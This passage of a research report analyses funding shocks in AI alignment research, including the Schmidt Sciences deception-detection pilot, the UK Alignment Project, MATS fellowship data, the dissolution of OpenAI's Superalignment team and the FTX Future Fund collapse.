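One would expect this from a subfield that produced many papers without a reliable way to tell which ones mattered. One might also expect it from any young subject after four years, particularly one whose early researchers aimed to understand networks rather than find immediate applications. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation founded by Eric and Wendy Schmidt, was more positive a year later. It wrote in 2026 that supervised probing is the best current method for detecting deception by language models, although no universal detector exists yet. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations, so this is a practical use of interpretability.

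That assessment comes from a call devoted to interpretability alone, which UC Santa Cruz's *Open call* (2026) announced to the university's scientists in March. Schmidt Sciences offered $300,000 to $1 million per project, over one to three years, for research on detecting and reducing deceptive behaviour. Applications closed on 26 May, with decisions due in the summer. The call doesn't state a total budget, so the size of the funding shock is unknown.

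The rules of the Schmidt Sciences call should make its results easier to judge than those of the 2021 request. Schmidt Sciences wants tools that outperform methods with no access to a model's weights. It excludes work on sparse autoencoders unless the work tests whether they help monitor or steer a model, and it welcomes evidence that simpler methods work better. Grantees may therefore write fewer papers than they would under looser rules, but a higher share may be useful.

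The call is a pilot, and Schmidt Sciences says that signs of meaningful progress may lead to a much larger investment. Such an investment would be a poor natural experiment because it would be a reward for progress.

Other events in the same months will also make the pilot harder to evaluate. Schmidt Sciences ran a broader call on trustworthy AI, with grants of up to $5 million and a deadline nine days before the pilot's. Anthropic published Natural Language Autoencoders in May, as applicants were finishing their proposals.

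### The UK's Alignment Project

The UK's AI Security Institute runs The Alignment Project, a fund to which OpenAI gave $7.5 million. The institute dates the fund's launch to 30 July 2025 and its first application deadline to 10 September. The institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101, worked with those applicants on their plans and budgets, and funded 60. A British government release, reposted by Granted AI, dates the awards to 20 February 2026 and places the projects in eight countries.

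The fund had over £15 million at its launch and £27 million by the time of the awards. *The Alignment Project* (AI Security Institute) gives a range of £50,000 to £1 million per grant, and the average comes to about £450,000. At that average, the original £15 million would have paid for 33 projects, so money from partners who joined later may have funded another 27. If those partners joined because the applications looked good, their contribution was not an external shock.

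At the exchange rate implied by OpenAI's contribution, £27 million is about $36 million, enough for 180 researcher-years. Spread over two years, that would add 15 per cent to the head count of 600 and about 4 per cent to the field's output. The relative increase could be far larger in a small subfield. A single £1 million grant for agent foundations would pay for nearly seven researcher-years in a subfield that had eight staff in 2025.

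The institute also provides computing power and access to an expert in alignment. This should help newcomers who lack a supervisor, and it reduces the risk that an evaluator will mistake a shortage of mentors for poor checkability. A grant is therefore worth more than its cash value, so a calculation based on pounds alone would overstate what money achieves.

The breadth of the fund is unusual. Its projects come from mathematics, learning theory, economics, cognitive science and other fields, and all of them received grants on the same day after the same review. Three examples show how much they differ:

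- LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building an AI system in which one part proposes hypotheses and another checks them.
- The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are applying the theory of incentives and information to the control of AI systems.
- The physicists Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are testing a training method designed to make it easier to predict what kind of model will result.

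All three build on the applicants' existing expertise. Silverstein had helped develop the training method before the grant, and Open Philanthropy had already funded Ganguli's interpretability work. As Myers found for NIH calls, researchers mostly apply when the topic is close to their past work.

This variety could let researchers compare easy-to-check and hard-to-check projects funded by the same source at the same time. Before any results appeared, independent experts would rate how easily others could check each project. After several years, a separate group would judge which results had held up and proved useful. The 41 shortlisted applicants who received no grant could help researchers estimate what would have happened without the money.

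The first step would be awkward because a single project can contain both kinds of claim. Anyone with enough computing power can test whether Silverstein and Ganguli's method trains a model faster, but it is much harder to settle whether more predictable training makes AI systems safer. It would be better to rate individual claims than whole projects.

The institute also selected proposals partly by how feasible and actionable they were, so it may have rejected most of the projects whose results would be hardest to judge. The selected projects would then vary less in checkability than alignment research as a whole, and comparing them would understate the effect of checkability.

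Sixty projects is a small sample for this purpose. Suppose that 30 are easy to check and 30 are hard, and that the main result holds up in 60 per cent of the first group and 40 per cent of the second. Even this gap of 20 percentage points, with a standard error of about 13 points, would fall short of the two standard errors that evaluators usually want.

It is also much too early for results. As of October 2026, less than eight months have passed since the grantees were announced, and most will barely have finished hiring. Some preprints may appear in 2027. The NIH evidence suggests allowing five years to judge whether the work holds up, which means 2031 at the earliest.

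A second round would add more projects and a second date, but now looks doubtful. In February 2026 the institute said that applications would reopen that summer, and in March the AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* still expected them to. By August its website said, without giving a reason, that the institute was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, although it expected to offer other academic grants.

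The missing round may also be a funding shock. Some researchers will have postponed a project to apply, much as stem cell researchers planned around federal money that then fell short of what they expected. If the institute's reason had nothing to do with the quality of the research, the shock would meet the requirement of an outside cause. Its size would still be unknown, because the institute had not announced a budget for the round.

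Researchers could also turn to other funds, such as the AI Security Institute's Challenge Fund, which offers grants of £50,000 to £200,000 for research that would not happen without its money. This condition is meant to prevent displacement, but applicants have a strong incentive to say they meet it.

### How the calls compare

The scores below are judgements based on the dates and estimates above. The doses assume that $1 million pays for five researcher-years. The doses for the two Open Philanthropy requests also depend on guesses about how much of the money went to interpretability.

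| Call | Dose | Outside cause | Coincident events | Traceable output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment Fast Grants, 2023 | Poor: about 7% of the field's staff | Poor: OpenAI had just opened up the first topic itself | Poor: the weak-to-strong paper and the AI Safety Fund | Poor: two winners identified, no list of papers |
| Open Philanthropy, 2021 (interpretability part) | Poor: about 14% of the subfield's staff | Poor: interest was already rising | Poor: ChatGPT came out during the grants | Fair: five named recipients whose papers anyone can look up |
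| Open Philanthropy, 2025 (model transparency part) | Fair: about 27% of the subfield's staff | Fair: partly a test of demand, but good applications could raise the budget | Poor: new benchmarks and other grants | Poor: no breakdown of awards by area |
| Schmidt Sciences, 2026 | Unknown: no total budget | Fair for the pilot, poor for any larger programme that follows its success | Poor: a second Schmidt call and Natural Language Autoencoders | None yet |
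| The Alignment Project, 2025–26 | Fair: about 15% of the field's staff, possibly far more in small subfields | Fair: no single breakthrough prompted it, but £12 million came after the launch | Poor: several other funds in the same period | None yet, but a public list of awards will make tracing possible |

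## The growth of training programmes

A funder who thinks alignment research is short of skilled people may prefer to pay for training. The best-documented training programme is MATS, a non-profit that runs research fellowships in Berkeley and London. The name used to stand for ML Alignment & Theory Scholars and now stands for Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security.

Applicants go through a central evaluation, and mentors then rank those they would like to supervise. The mentors are researchers at places such as Anthropic, Redwood Research and the UK's AI Security Institute. According to MATS's *Summer 2026*, fellows work full-time on a project for 10 to 12 weeks and meet their mentor for at least an hour a week. They can then apply for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months, and MATS has recently accepted about 80 per cent of those who applied.

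For autumn 2026, MATS offers fellows a mentor, $5,000 a month to live on and $8,000 a month for computing, as well as housing, meals and travel. If fellows produce more than they otherwise would, it will be hard to separate the effect of the money from that of the mentoring.

### From 31 fellows to 120

MATS's *Summer 2022* lists 31 fellows and seven mentors for the first full-scale cohort. MATS's *Winter 2024* covers the winter 2023–24 cohort, and *Michael Pearce*, a profile on the MATS website, covers summer 2024. The summer 2025 cohort sizes are less certain because they come from Longterm Wiki, a machine-written reference site. *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, by Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues, reports 429 applications for winter 2023–24, and MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* gives the later totals.

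| Cohort | Fellows | Mentors | Fellows per mentor | Applications | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2022 | 31 | 7 | 4.4 | Unknown | 33% |
| Winter 2023–24 | 63 | 20 | 3.2 | 429 | 15% |
| Summer 2024 | About 90 | 40 | 2.3 | 1,184 | 8% |
| Winter 2024–25 | 77 | 38 | 2.0 | 878 | 9% |
| Summer 2025 | 98 | 57 | 1.7 | 1,454 | 7% |
| Summer 2026 | 120 | 100 | 1.2 | 2,210 | 5% |

Among completed applications, the acceptance rate at MATS fell from 7 per cent in summer 2025 to 5 per cent in 2026. The comparison is loose, since MATS changed its application process in 2026 and people may now have to do less to complete an application. MATS itself reports a rate of 4.3 per cent for summer 2025, but it counts everyone who entered the first stage, so comparing that figure with the 5 per cent for 2026 would make the programme appear to have become easier to get into.

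MATS grew from 31 fellows to 120 in four years, an average of 40 per cent a year. Among consecutive cohorts in the table, the largest increase was 43 per cent, between winter 2023–24 and summer 2024, and intake fell by 14 per cent the following winter. This growth is hard to call a funding shock because no date separates a "before" from an "after", and an evaluator who allowed for past growth would subtract most of the change. MATS has also grown partly because more people want to work on AI safety, and some of them would have found another way into the field.

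The number of fellows understates how much labour MATS adds, because the extension has become much longer. In winter 2023–24, 63 fellows worked for ten weeks and 36 of them continued for four months, which adds up to about 24 person-years. In summer 2026, 120 fellows worked for up to 12 weeks. If 96 of them continue for nine months, the cohort will supply about 100 person-years, twice what OpenAI's Fast Grants could pay for. That would be about four times the labour of the earlier cohort, from slightly less than twice as many fellows. Researchers looking for a shock in MATS's history might therefore learn more from when the extension was lengthened than from changes in intake.

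A more sudden change began on 28 September 2026, when MATS started its first autumn cohort. MATS now plans three cohorts a year. If the new one is as large as the others, annual intake will rise by half. No breakthrough in a particular subfield seems to have prompted the decision to add a cohort. But the extra fellows will be spread over seven tracks, two of them new, and as of early October they have barely begun.

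### What fellows publish

The fullest data on fellows' publications come from MATS (2026), a set of 31 unsigned analyses dated 10 May 2026. The writer had access to MATS's application records and mentors' ratings, so the work is probably internal, but a search turned up no confirmation from the organisation. A remark that a problem with the data had been "saved to project memory" suggests that a language model did part of the analysis. The text also contains errors, such as describing the summer 2026 programme as having just started when it was not due to begin until June.

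The data match at least one figure that MATS has published under its own name. MATS reported that about 75 per cent of the fellows in its spring 2024 extension published their research in some form, and the figure in the anonymous analysis is 19 of 25, or 76 per cent.

MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?*, one of the 31 analyses, counts fellows with at least one publication. It lists each fellow only under their last stage, so the table below separates those who stopped after the main programme from those who went on to an extension.

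| Cohort | Published, main programme only | Published, with extension | Published, all fellows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2023–24 | 14 of 26 | 19 of 25 | 65% |
| Summer 2024 | 26 of 42 | 31 of 33 | 76% |
| Winter 2024–25 | 19 of 27 | 37 of 46 | 77% |
| Summer 2025 | 10 of 21 | 47 of 75 | 59% |
| Winter 2026 | 12 of 87 | None listed | 14% |

The fall from 31 of 33 to 12 of 87 mostly reflects how long the fellows had had to publish. MATS's *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* estimates that the summer 2024 fellows had had about two years and the winter 2026 fellows about six months. The 33 were also probably more likely to publish from the start, because getting an extension in 2024 required a mentor's endorsement and usually a grant from an outside funder. Many fellows told MATS that the extension was often the only part of the programme in which they produced work that others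 could assess. The 87 include everyone the tracker lists for their cohort, before any extension could have had much effect.

Differences in time to publish can't fully explain the results, because the winter 2023–24 cohort had the longest and is still behind the two that followed it. That gap is 11 or 12 percentage points, with a standard error of about 8, so it may be due to chance. A fairer comparison would count what each cohort published within a fixed period of starting, for example 18 months. This would require only publication dates, but nobody seems to have done it.

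### Whether later fellows are as good

Mentors' ratings of MATS fellows show little sign of decline, although a programme that grows fourfold might have to accept weaker people, so that each extra place would add less than the last. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* reports that mentors rate fellows on domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to its mission. On a ten-point scale, the average was 7.2 in summer 2024, 7.3 the next winter, 7.2 in summer 2025 and 7.5 in winter 2026.

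The share of fellows with an average of at least 8 was less steady, at 22, 33, 25 and 40 per cent. MATS says it hovers around 25 to 35 per cent and sees no clear improvement, but the last rise, from 25 to 40 per cent, is more than two standard errors. The winter 2026 fellows may have been better, and their mentors may also have been more generous, since many mentors change between cohorts and nothing holds them to a common standard. The four scores tend to rise and fall together, so they probably reflect one general impression of each fellow.

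MATS's application data explained only 8 per cent of the variation in mentors' ratings in winter 2024–25, 34 per cent in summer 2025 and 26 per cent in winter 2026. MATS summarises this as "at most ~25%", although two of its own figures are higher. Scores on a standard programming test predicted who got in but were almost unrelated to mentors' later ratings.

This suggests that applicants just below the admission cutoff resemble those just above it, which would suit the proposed study of near-miss applicants. Selection may still be useful, because mentors rate only the people MATS admits, and the rejected applicants might have done far worse. If nearly everyone admitted can program well, small differences in their test scores will not matter much.

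Applications predict publication somewhat better. Given one fellow who published and one who did not, the statistical models in MATS correctly identify the one who published about three times in four. This figure is probably too high, because the author tested each model on the same few dozen fellows used to build it. For the two most recent cohorts, the best predictor was a rating of the applicant's earlier publications. Some of what fellows publish after MATS is therefore probably the kind of work they would have produced anyway.

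### What alumni say about the counterfactual

The most direct way to find out what fellows would have done without MATS is to ask them. In 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, and 72 of them (46 per cent) replied. Of the respondents, 68 per cent had published alignment research during or after the programme, most often as a post on LessWrong. 78 per cent said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS.

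Both figures are uncertain. Roughly 85 alumni did not reply. The true share of alumni who had published would be 31 per cent if none of these had, and 85 per cent if all of them had. The 78 per cent combines two different answers, since someone who says "possibly" also thinks the work might well have appeared anyway. Alumni also have reasons to rate a programme favourably when it paid them and helped their careers. They were more restrained about quality, with only 8 per cent saying that MATS had made their publication "much" better.

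Fellows' accounts are probably more reliable at the start of the programme, when they don't yet have any results to explain. In winter 2023–24, Rocket and colleagues asked fellows what they would have been doing without the programme. Twenty-four per cent said independent alignment research without a mentor, and another 13 per cent said independent alignment research with one. So up to 37 per cent would have worked on alignment anyway, though perhaps less productively. Counting all of the fellows' time as new labour would overstate how much labour the programme added.

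The analysis covers 106 of the 123 people who answered the survey in the third quarter of 2025. Of these, 68 (64 per cent) said they had published something since MATS. MATS warns that engaged and successful alumni are more likely to respond. This seems true for winter 2023–24, when all ten respondents had published, compared with 65 per cent in the publication data. But for the next two cohorts the survey figures are 74 and 73 per cent, slightly below the 76 and 77 per cent in the publication data, which also cover several more months. The bias may therefore be smaller than one would expect, at least for publications.

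I would not extend that trust to the employment figures.

The survey lists all four respondents from the spring 2024 extension as working at both an AI safety organisation and a frontier AI company. MATS followed up with 18 fellows from the same extension about five months after it ended and found one at a frontier company, in a job unrelated to safety. Job changes could explain the discrepancy, but a coding error seems more likely.

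When asked how MATS had helped them, 32 respondents chose better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. The last three mainly help a person get hired. If the number of alignment jobs is fixed, a stronger CV affects who gets one, and the field gains only to the extent that the person hired is better than whoever would otherwise have had the job.

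### The shift away from interpretability

MATS's decision to reduce its focus on interpretability is closer to a funding shock than its overall growth is. In winter 2023–24, 52 per cent of fellows' presentations featured interpretability. Rocket and colleagues announced afterwards that MATS would move away from "such a large interpretability dominance". By winter 2024–25, according to MATS, 18 of 77 fellows were in the interpretability track.

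The table shows how MATS divided fellows' research before and after the decision. The first winter's numbers of fellows are estimated from percentages, and the tracks may not have had exactly the same boundaries in both years.

| Track | Winter 2023–24 | Plan for summer 2024 | Winter 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 44% (about 28 fellows) | 35% | 23% (18 fellows) |
| Oversight and control | 17% (about 11) | 27% | 31% (24) |
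| Evaluations | 18% (about 11) | 17% | 22% (17) |

Interpretability lost about 10 fellows, and oversight and control gained about 13. Because both tracks belong to the same programme, comparing them removes the effect of anything that changed for all fellows, such as the stipend or staff support.

The shift away from interpretability may have been related to how the research was going. MATS wanted a more balanced portfolio, and interpretability was still the most popular area among mentor applicants. But 12 outside advisers also rated the applicants for winter 2024–25, and MATS accepted 7 of 24 in interpretability, compared with 11 of 18 in oversight and control. Half of the advisers worked on interpretability, so the group is unlikely to have been prejudiced against it. The advisers may have thought that the interpretability applicants were weaker, or that the subfield had become less promising.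 In the second case, the shift was partly a response to expected progress.

The effect on interpretability would be too small to detect. If fellows continued into the extension at the same rate as in winter 2023–24, ten fellows would supply about four person-years of work, equivalent to 3 per cent of the 122 interpretability staff in the 2025 head count. With an output elasticity of 0.3, losing them would reduce the subfield's output by 1 per cent. An effect would be easier to detect in control, which is a smaller subfield. If half of the 13 extra fellows worked on control, they added 5 to 50 per cent to its staff, depending on which end of Arb Research's estimate is right.

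A more practical test would use only MATS's own fellows. Someone could list the papers from each track in both winters and ask independent judges, several years later, which results had held up. If the extra fellows in oversight and control produced useful results at about the same rate as the earlier ones, that would favour the resource explanation. The comparison should separate oversight from control, because control experiments are often easier to check than proposals for overseeing systems that don't exist yet.

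The samples here are also small, so only a very large change in the share of fellows who produce a useful result would stand out. With 11 fellows before and 24 after, the standard error of that change is about 17 percentage points. It would help to know whether the 17 interpretability mentors whom MATS turned down found assistants elsewhere. If they did, the cut moved interpretability research out of MATS without reducing it much.

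### How short are mentors?

Rocket and colleagues say that mentors' time is the main limit on MATS. In their survey, 95 per cent of mentors said that supervising one more fellow would have taken time from their own projects. If they are right, paying for more fellows will add less research than the number of fellows suggests.

Yet many people want to be mentors. For winter 2024–25, 87 people applied to mentor at MATS. Together they asked for 223 fellows, when MATS expected to take 80. Another 115 applied to mentor the following summer. In winter 2023–24, MATS lacked the funding to admit as many fellows as its chosen mentors wanted. The shortage seems to be of mentors whom the advisers rate highly, and for a while funding was at least as scarce.

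In the table of cohorts, the number of fellows per mentor fell from 4.4 in 2022 to 1.2 in 2026, which suggests that supervision has become much less stretched. This probably exaggerates the improvement, because several mentors now often share a project. The proportion of fellows who published rose between winter 2023–24 and winter 2024–25, as the ratio fell from 3.2 to 2.0, but the rise is small enough to be due to chance.

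Whether mentoring increases total research output in the short run depends on how much more productive mentors are than fellows. Fellows in winter 2023–24 reported communicating with their mentor for an average of three hours a week. If a fellow works 40 hours a week, the programme adds to total output as long as an hour of the mentor's own research is worth less than about 13 hours of the fellow's. If 37 per cent of fellows would have done alignment research anyway, that threshold falls to about eight hours. Some senior researchers may well be above it. For them, the case for mentoring depends on what their fellows do in later years.

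Other programmes compete for the same supervisors. According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete research fellowships in the field in 2026, several times the 600 staff counted in 2025. If each fellow needs three hours of mentoring a week for three months, that is nearly three hours a week for each of those 600, averaged over the year. Most of them don't mentor, so the load on those who do must be much heavier. The other programmes also make MATS harder to evaluate, because applicants it rejects may get similar training elsewhere.

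MATS may already have the data for a small test of how much mentors' attention matters. In winter 2024–25 some mentors took fewer fellows than MATS had offered them, and MATS gave the spare places to other mentors, who ended up with more fellows than planned for a reason unrelated to their own research. MATS favoured mentors with high ratings when it reassigned the places, so a fair test would compare them with equally rated mentors who got no extra fellows. If the fellows of mentors with extra fellows produced less, that would be evidence that supervision limits what new researchers can do.

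## Dissolved teams and withdrawn money

Losses can be more informative than grants, because a researcher may die or lose her job for reasons unrelated to how her work is going. Economists have studied two such losses, the dismissal of scientists in Nazi Germany and the early deaths of eminent biomedical researchers.

### Scientists who lost their colleagues

In April 1933 the Nazi government passed a law expelling Jewish and "politically unreliable" people from the civil service, which included most German professors. By the end of 1934 the government had dismissed 13.6 per cent of the country's university physicists, 13.1 per cent of its chemists and 18.3 per cent of its mathematicians. *Peer Effects in Science* (Waldinger, 2009) used records from all 33 German universities between 1925 and 1938 to follow the scientists who kept their posts.

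The Nazi government dismissed scientists for their ancestry or politics, regardless of whether their research was about to succeed. The dismissals also varied widely between departments. Göttingen lost 40 per cent of its physicists and almost 60 per cent of its mathematicians, but no chemists. Waldinger could therefore compare scientists who lost colleagues with scientists in the same subject whose departments were intact. Most of the vacant posts could not be filled quickly, so the loss lasted long enough to affect publications.

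He found no effect on the people who remained in the same department. The published version, *Peer effects in science* (2011), reports that this was true even when the department had lost very high-quality scientists. But according to the 2009 version, losing an average coauthor made a physicist about 13 per cent less productive and a chemist about 16.5 per cent less. This effect appeared only if the two had written something together in the previous four years.

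These findings are consistent, because only 4 or 5 per cent of papers in the two subjects had a coauthor from the same university. If alignment research is similar, the harm from dissolving a team will appear among its members' coauthors, wherever they work.

Losing equipment seems to do less damage than losing people. In *Bombs, brains, and science* (Waldinger, 2016), a 10 per cent loss of scientists reduced output by 0.2 standard deviations, and the reduction persisted. A 10 per cent loss of physical capital to wartime bombing reduced output by 0.05 standard deviations, and output later recovered. An alignment team short of computing power might also recover once it gets more chips, although a computing budget is not closely comparable to a laboratory building.

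Studies of scientists' early deaths are closer to the present. In *Superstar Extinction*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008) identified 112 leading life scientists who died suddenly while still active. They excluded another 136 whose deaths colleagues could have anticipated and planned for. They then matched the dead scientists' coauthors with similar coauthors of leading scientists who had lived. After a death, the coauthors' quality-adjusted output fell by 5 to 8 per cent and did not recover.

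The fall was steeper for coauthors who worked on topics similar to the star's, but no steeper for coauthors of stars with good connections at the NIH. The coauthors therefore seem to have lost a source of ideas rather than a patron.

In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) later studied what happened to whole subfields after 452 star scientists died while active, 185 of them suddenly. They used an algorithm that groups papers by subject to define 3,076 small subfields around the stars' recent work, and compared these with 31,142 subfields around living stars of similar age and standing. The two groups had followed similar trends until the deaths, and the main results held for both sudden and expected deaths.

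| Who wrote the papers | Change in papers after the death | Change in NIH awards |
|---|---|---|
| The star's past collaborators | −20.7% | −23.3% |
| Everyone else | +8.6% | +11.6% |
| Whole subfield | +5.2% | +4.7% |

The figures in the bottom row are positive but too imprecise to rule out no change. Collaborators wrote only about 11 per cent of the papers to begin with, so a small percentage gain among everyone else outweighed their large percentage loss.

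The newcomers' work was also good, at least by citations. Papers by non-collaborators that ranked in the top 1 per cent for citations became 38 per cent more common, while those in the bottom quarter did not. Most of the newcomers came from other fields and built less on the star's work. Azoulay and his coauthors think that outsiders had been reluctant to challenge a leading figure while she was alive.

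When a scientist died, the NIH's money remained available for others (see the second column of the table), but when a company closes a team, the team's budget may go to something else entirely. American medical schools also had more than 200,000 faculty members in 2015, so plenty of outsiders could step in, whereas technical AI safety has only about 600 people in all. We therefore can't conclude from these deaths that alignment research could benefit from losing its leading people.

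### Superalignment and its missing computers

OpenAI founded its Superalignment team on 5 July 2023 to work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. In the announcement, *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the company promised the team, over four years, 20 per cent of the computing power OpenAI had secured by then. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, led the team.

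This was an enormous funding shock on paper, but the computing power seems never to have arrived. The team was also not all new. AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating 'Superintelligent' AI* (2023) reports that Leike said at the time that most of OpenAI's previous alignment team had joined the new one.

Six people familiar with the team told Kahn (*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, 2024) that it never received anything close to 20 per cent of OpenAI's computing power, and that the company's leadership routinely refused its requests for extra capacity between quarterly budgets. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. According to a summary by Tech Brew, a New Yorker investigation from April 2026 (dated in Semafor, *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness*, 2026) put the team's share at around 1 to 2 per cent, on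 the company's oldest hardware. The two reports may rely on some of the same people, so the second may not independently confirm the first.

One of Kahn's sources said that nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20 per cent. It could have meant 20 per cent in each of the four years, 5 per cent a year, or very little until the fourth year. The promise also referred to the computing power OpenAI had in July 2023. If the company's total hypothetically tripled every year, a fifth of the 2023 amount would be 7 per cent of the total after one year and 2 per cent after two. OpenAI could then have kept its promise while giving the team only a small share of its computing power. But Kahn's sources compared the team's allocation with the 2023 amount and still found it far too low.

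Anyone who took the announcement at face value would therefore underestimate what a given amount of computing power can achieve. The team's papers would seem like little output for a fifth of OpenAI's computing power, but the team produced them with a small fraction of that.

The withdrawal has no clear date either. Five of Kahn's sources said access to computing power got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever and other board members tried and failed to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman. Another said the shortage had existed from the start. So the months before the closure were not a normal baseline for the months after it.

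Sutskever and Leike left in mid-May 2024, and on 17 May Goldman (2024) relayed a Bloomberg report that OpenAI had dissolved the Superalignment team. The company reassigned the remaining members, about 25 people. In August, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo said that only about 16 of roughly 30 people working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI) were left (Goldman, *Exodus at OpenAI*, 2024). His count includes people outside the Superalignment team, and the departures took place over several months.

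Whether the closure had an outside cause is debatable. Leike complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled for computing power. Those complaints are about priorities and are little evidence of how well the research was going. But Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, responded that they wanted more testing of models under development rather than theoretical work on future ones. If they had come to think that Superalignment's research was unlikely to be useful, the closure was partly a response to the research itself.

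### Three ways to count the papers

An evaluator could measure the closure's effect on the output of OpenAI, of the team's former members, or of the subfield. These effects can differ widely. Suppose, for example, that a company's team of 20 researchers writes 20 papers a year in a subfield where everyone else writes 80. The company closes the team, and ten of the researchers leave. A year later, the ten who stayed write 8 papers, the ten who left write 11 for their new employers, and everyone else writes 105.

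| Whose papers | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's | 20 | 8 | −60% |
| The original 20 researchers', wherever they work | 20 | 19 | −5% |
| The whole subfield's | 100 | 124 | +24% |

A journalist could cite the first row to argue that the closure was a disaster, and the company could cite the third to argue that it did no harm. If the subfield normally grew by 30 per cent a year, it should have reached 130 papers, so the closure may have prevented six, which is close to nothing given how much such counts vary by chance.

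The first row mostly shows where the researchers now work. The second is better for judging how the upheaval affected them, but it leaves out their coauthors, the group that suffered in Waldinger's study. The third matters most to a funder who wants alignment research to advance, but it is the least likely to reveal an effect.

The second row could also flatter the closure if the people who left took jobs that other alignment researchers would otherwise have had.

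For Superalignment, the first count would go wrong immediately if it began in May 2024. Within about two months of the closure, OpenAI published three papers that came out of the team's work:

- *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, on finding concepts inside GPT-4
- *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, on training a model to find mistakes in code
- *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, on training a model to write solutions that a weaker model can check

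Leike is an author of all three papers, though he had already left. The papers came from work done before the closure, so looking only at the period just after it would wrongly suggest that the closure made the team more productive. Any damage would have begun to show some months later.

By then OpenAI's publications had become a less reliable guide to its research. Kokotajlo described a "chilling effect" on people trying to publish about the risks of AGI, and said that the company's communications and lobbying staff had more influence over what was appropriate to publish. If he was right, OpenAI's papers could have declined faster than its research. The reorganisation also made the remaining research harder to follow. Holmes reports in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea* that OpenAI said it had folded the team into its wider research arm. Kokotajlo said that some of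 those who stayed were allowed to continue similar projects on other teams.

Many of those who left also continued. Leike went to Anthropic, as did Jan Hendrik Kirchner, who later co-wrote the paper on the 2026 experiment in which AI agents beat human researchers' best ideas for fixing alignment failures. Automating alignment research was Superalignment's main goal, so in this case the work moved to another company with the people. Sutskever instead founded Safe Superintelligence, a start-up that said it would release no product until it had built a safe superintelligence. Such a company has little reason to publish, and a count of papers would miss whatever its researchers discover but don't publish.

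Silva's figures are the best available for the third count. Conference papers on safety more than doubled between 2024 and 2025, so the closure did not stop the field from growing. Even if all 14 people Kokotajlo counted as having left OpenAI had given up alignment research, a field of about 450 would have lost only 3 per cent of its staff. At an output elasticity of 0.3, that would have reduced its output by 1 per cent, or about six papers in 2024.

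Nobody seems to have made the second count, although it would be fairly easy. Someone could list who was on the team in early 2024, collect their papers from 2022 to 2026, and compare them with papers by safety researchers with similar records at other companies. Google DeepMind would make a better comparison than Anthropic, because Anthropic hired several of the people who left and may have become more productive as a result.

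### A loss and a gain in the same spring

The closure also complicates studies of the Superalignment Fast Grants. The team that had designed the programme disbanded three months after the application deadline, and about two months after OpenAI was due to choose the winners.

The grants could pay for about 33 people for 18 months, and OpenAI lost up to 14. Even if all 14 had left the field, alignment research would have gained a net 19 people, or about 4 per cent of its staff. A comparison of the field's output before and after the spring of 2024 would therefore reflect this small net change, not the separate effects of the grants and the departures.

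A comparison subfield wouldn't help either. The grants and the team covered the same topics, including weak-to-strong generalisation and scalable oversight, so any subfield unaffected by one shock would probably have been unaffected by the other.

Researchers could separate papers by grant winners from papers by former members of the team, because the winners' papers should acknowledge the programme and the former members are easy to look up by name. But the two groups were not entirely separate. A winner who made little progress may have had too little money, or may have lost the adviser at OpenAI she was counting on.

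Later closures at OpenAI are of little use for this purpose. In October 2024 the company disbanded its AGI Readiness team, which mainly gave policy advice. In February 2026 it disbanded its small Mission Alignment team, which mainly explained the company's mission to its staff and the public. Neither team was a major source of alignment experiments, so closing them would have had little direct effect on the papers counted here.

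### The collapse of the FTX Future Fund

The funding shock least connected to alignment research was the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in November 2022. Earlier that year the FTX Future Fund, a philanthropy financed by the exchange's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, and his associates, had become one of the largest funders of work on risks from AI. In November, FTX's customers rushed to withdraw their money and the company could not pay them. The fund's staff resigned on 10 November, warning that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its promised grants. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day, and a jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud.

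No result in interpretability or agent foundations caused this, and hardly any researchers can have expected it. It is about as close to a cause from outside the field as alignment research is likely to get.

The size of the loss is much less clear. By the end of June 2022 the fund had made 262 grants and investments worth $132 million, but these also covered pandemics, forecasting and other subjects. If a fifth of the money was for technical alignment research and half of that was still unpaid in November (both are guesses), the field would have lost about $13 million. At five researcher-years per $1 million, that would have paid for 33 people for two years. The field had about 300 full-time staff, so this would have been a loss of 11 per cent. With an output elasticity of 0.3, the field's output would have fallen by about 3 per cent.

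On Silva's count for 2023, that is about five papers, too few to tell from chance.

Other funders made up for part of the loss. Open Philanthropy invited grantees who had lost FTX money to apply for support. But it also paused most new commitments in this area while it decided how much more selective to become now that there was less money for the same causes. Its own resources had also shrunk, because most of its money came from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and shares in Facebook's parent company Meta lost more than 60 per cent of their value in 2022. The Future Fund's collapse may therefore have hurt some researchers who had never applied to it, while some of its grantees lost nothing.

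At least one recipient, the non-profit Alignment Research Center, chose to return its $1.25 million grant because it thought the money belonged to FTX's customers and creditors. FTX's largest contribution to an AI company was a $500 million investment in Anthropic, which kept the cash after the bankruptcy while FTX's administrators sold the shares. A list of promised grants would therefore overstate some losses and understate others.

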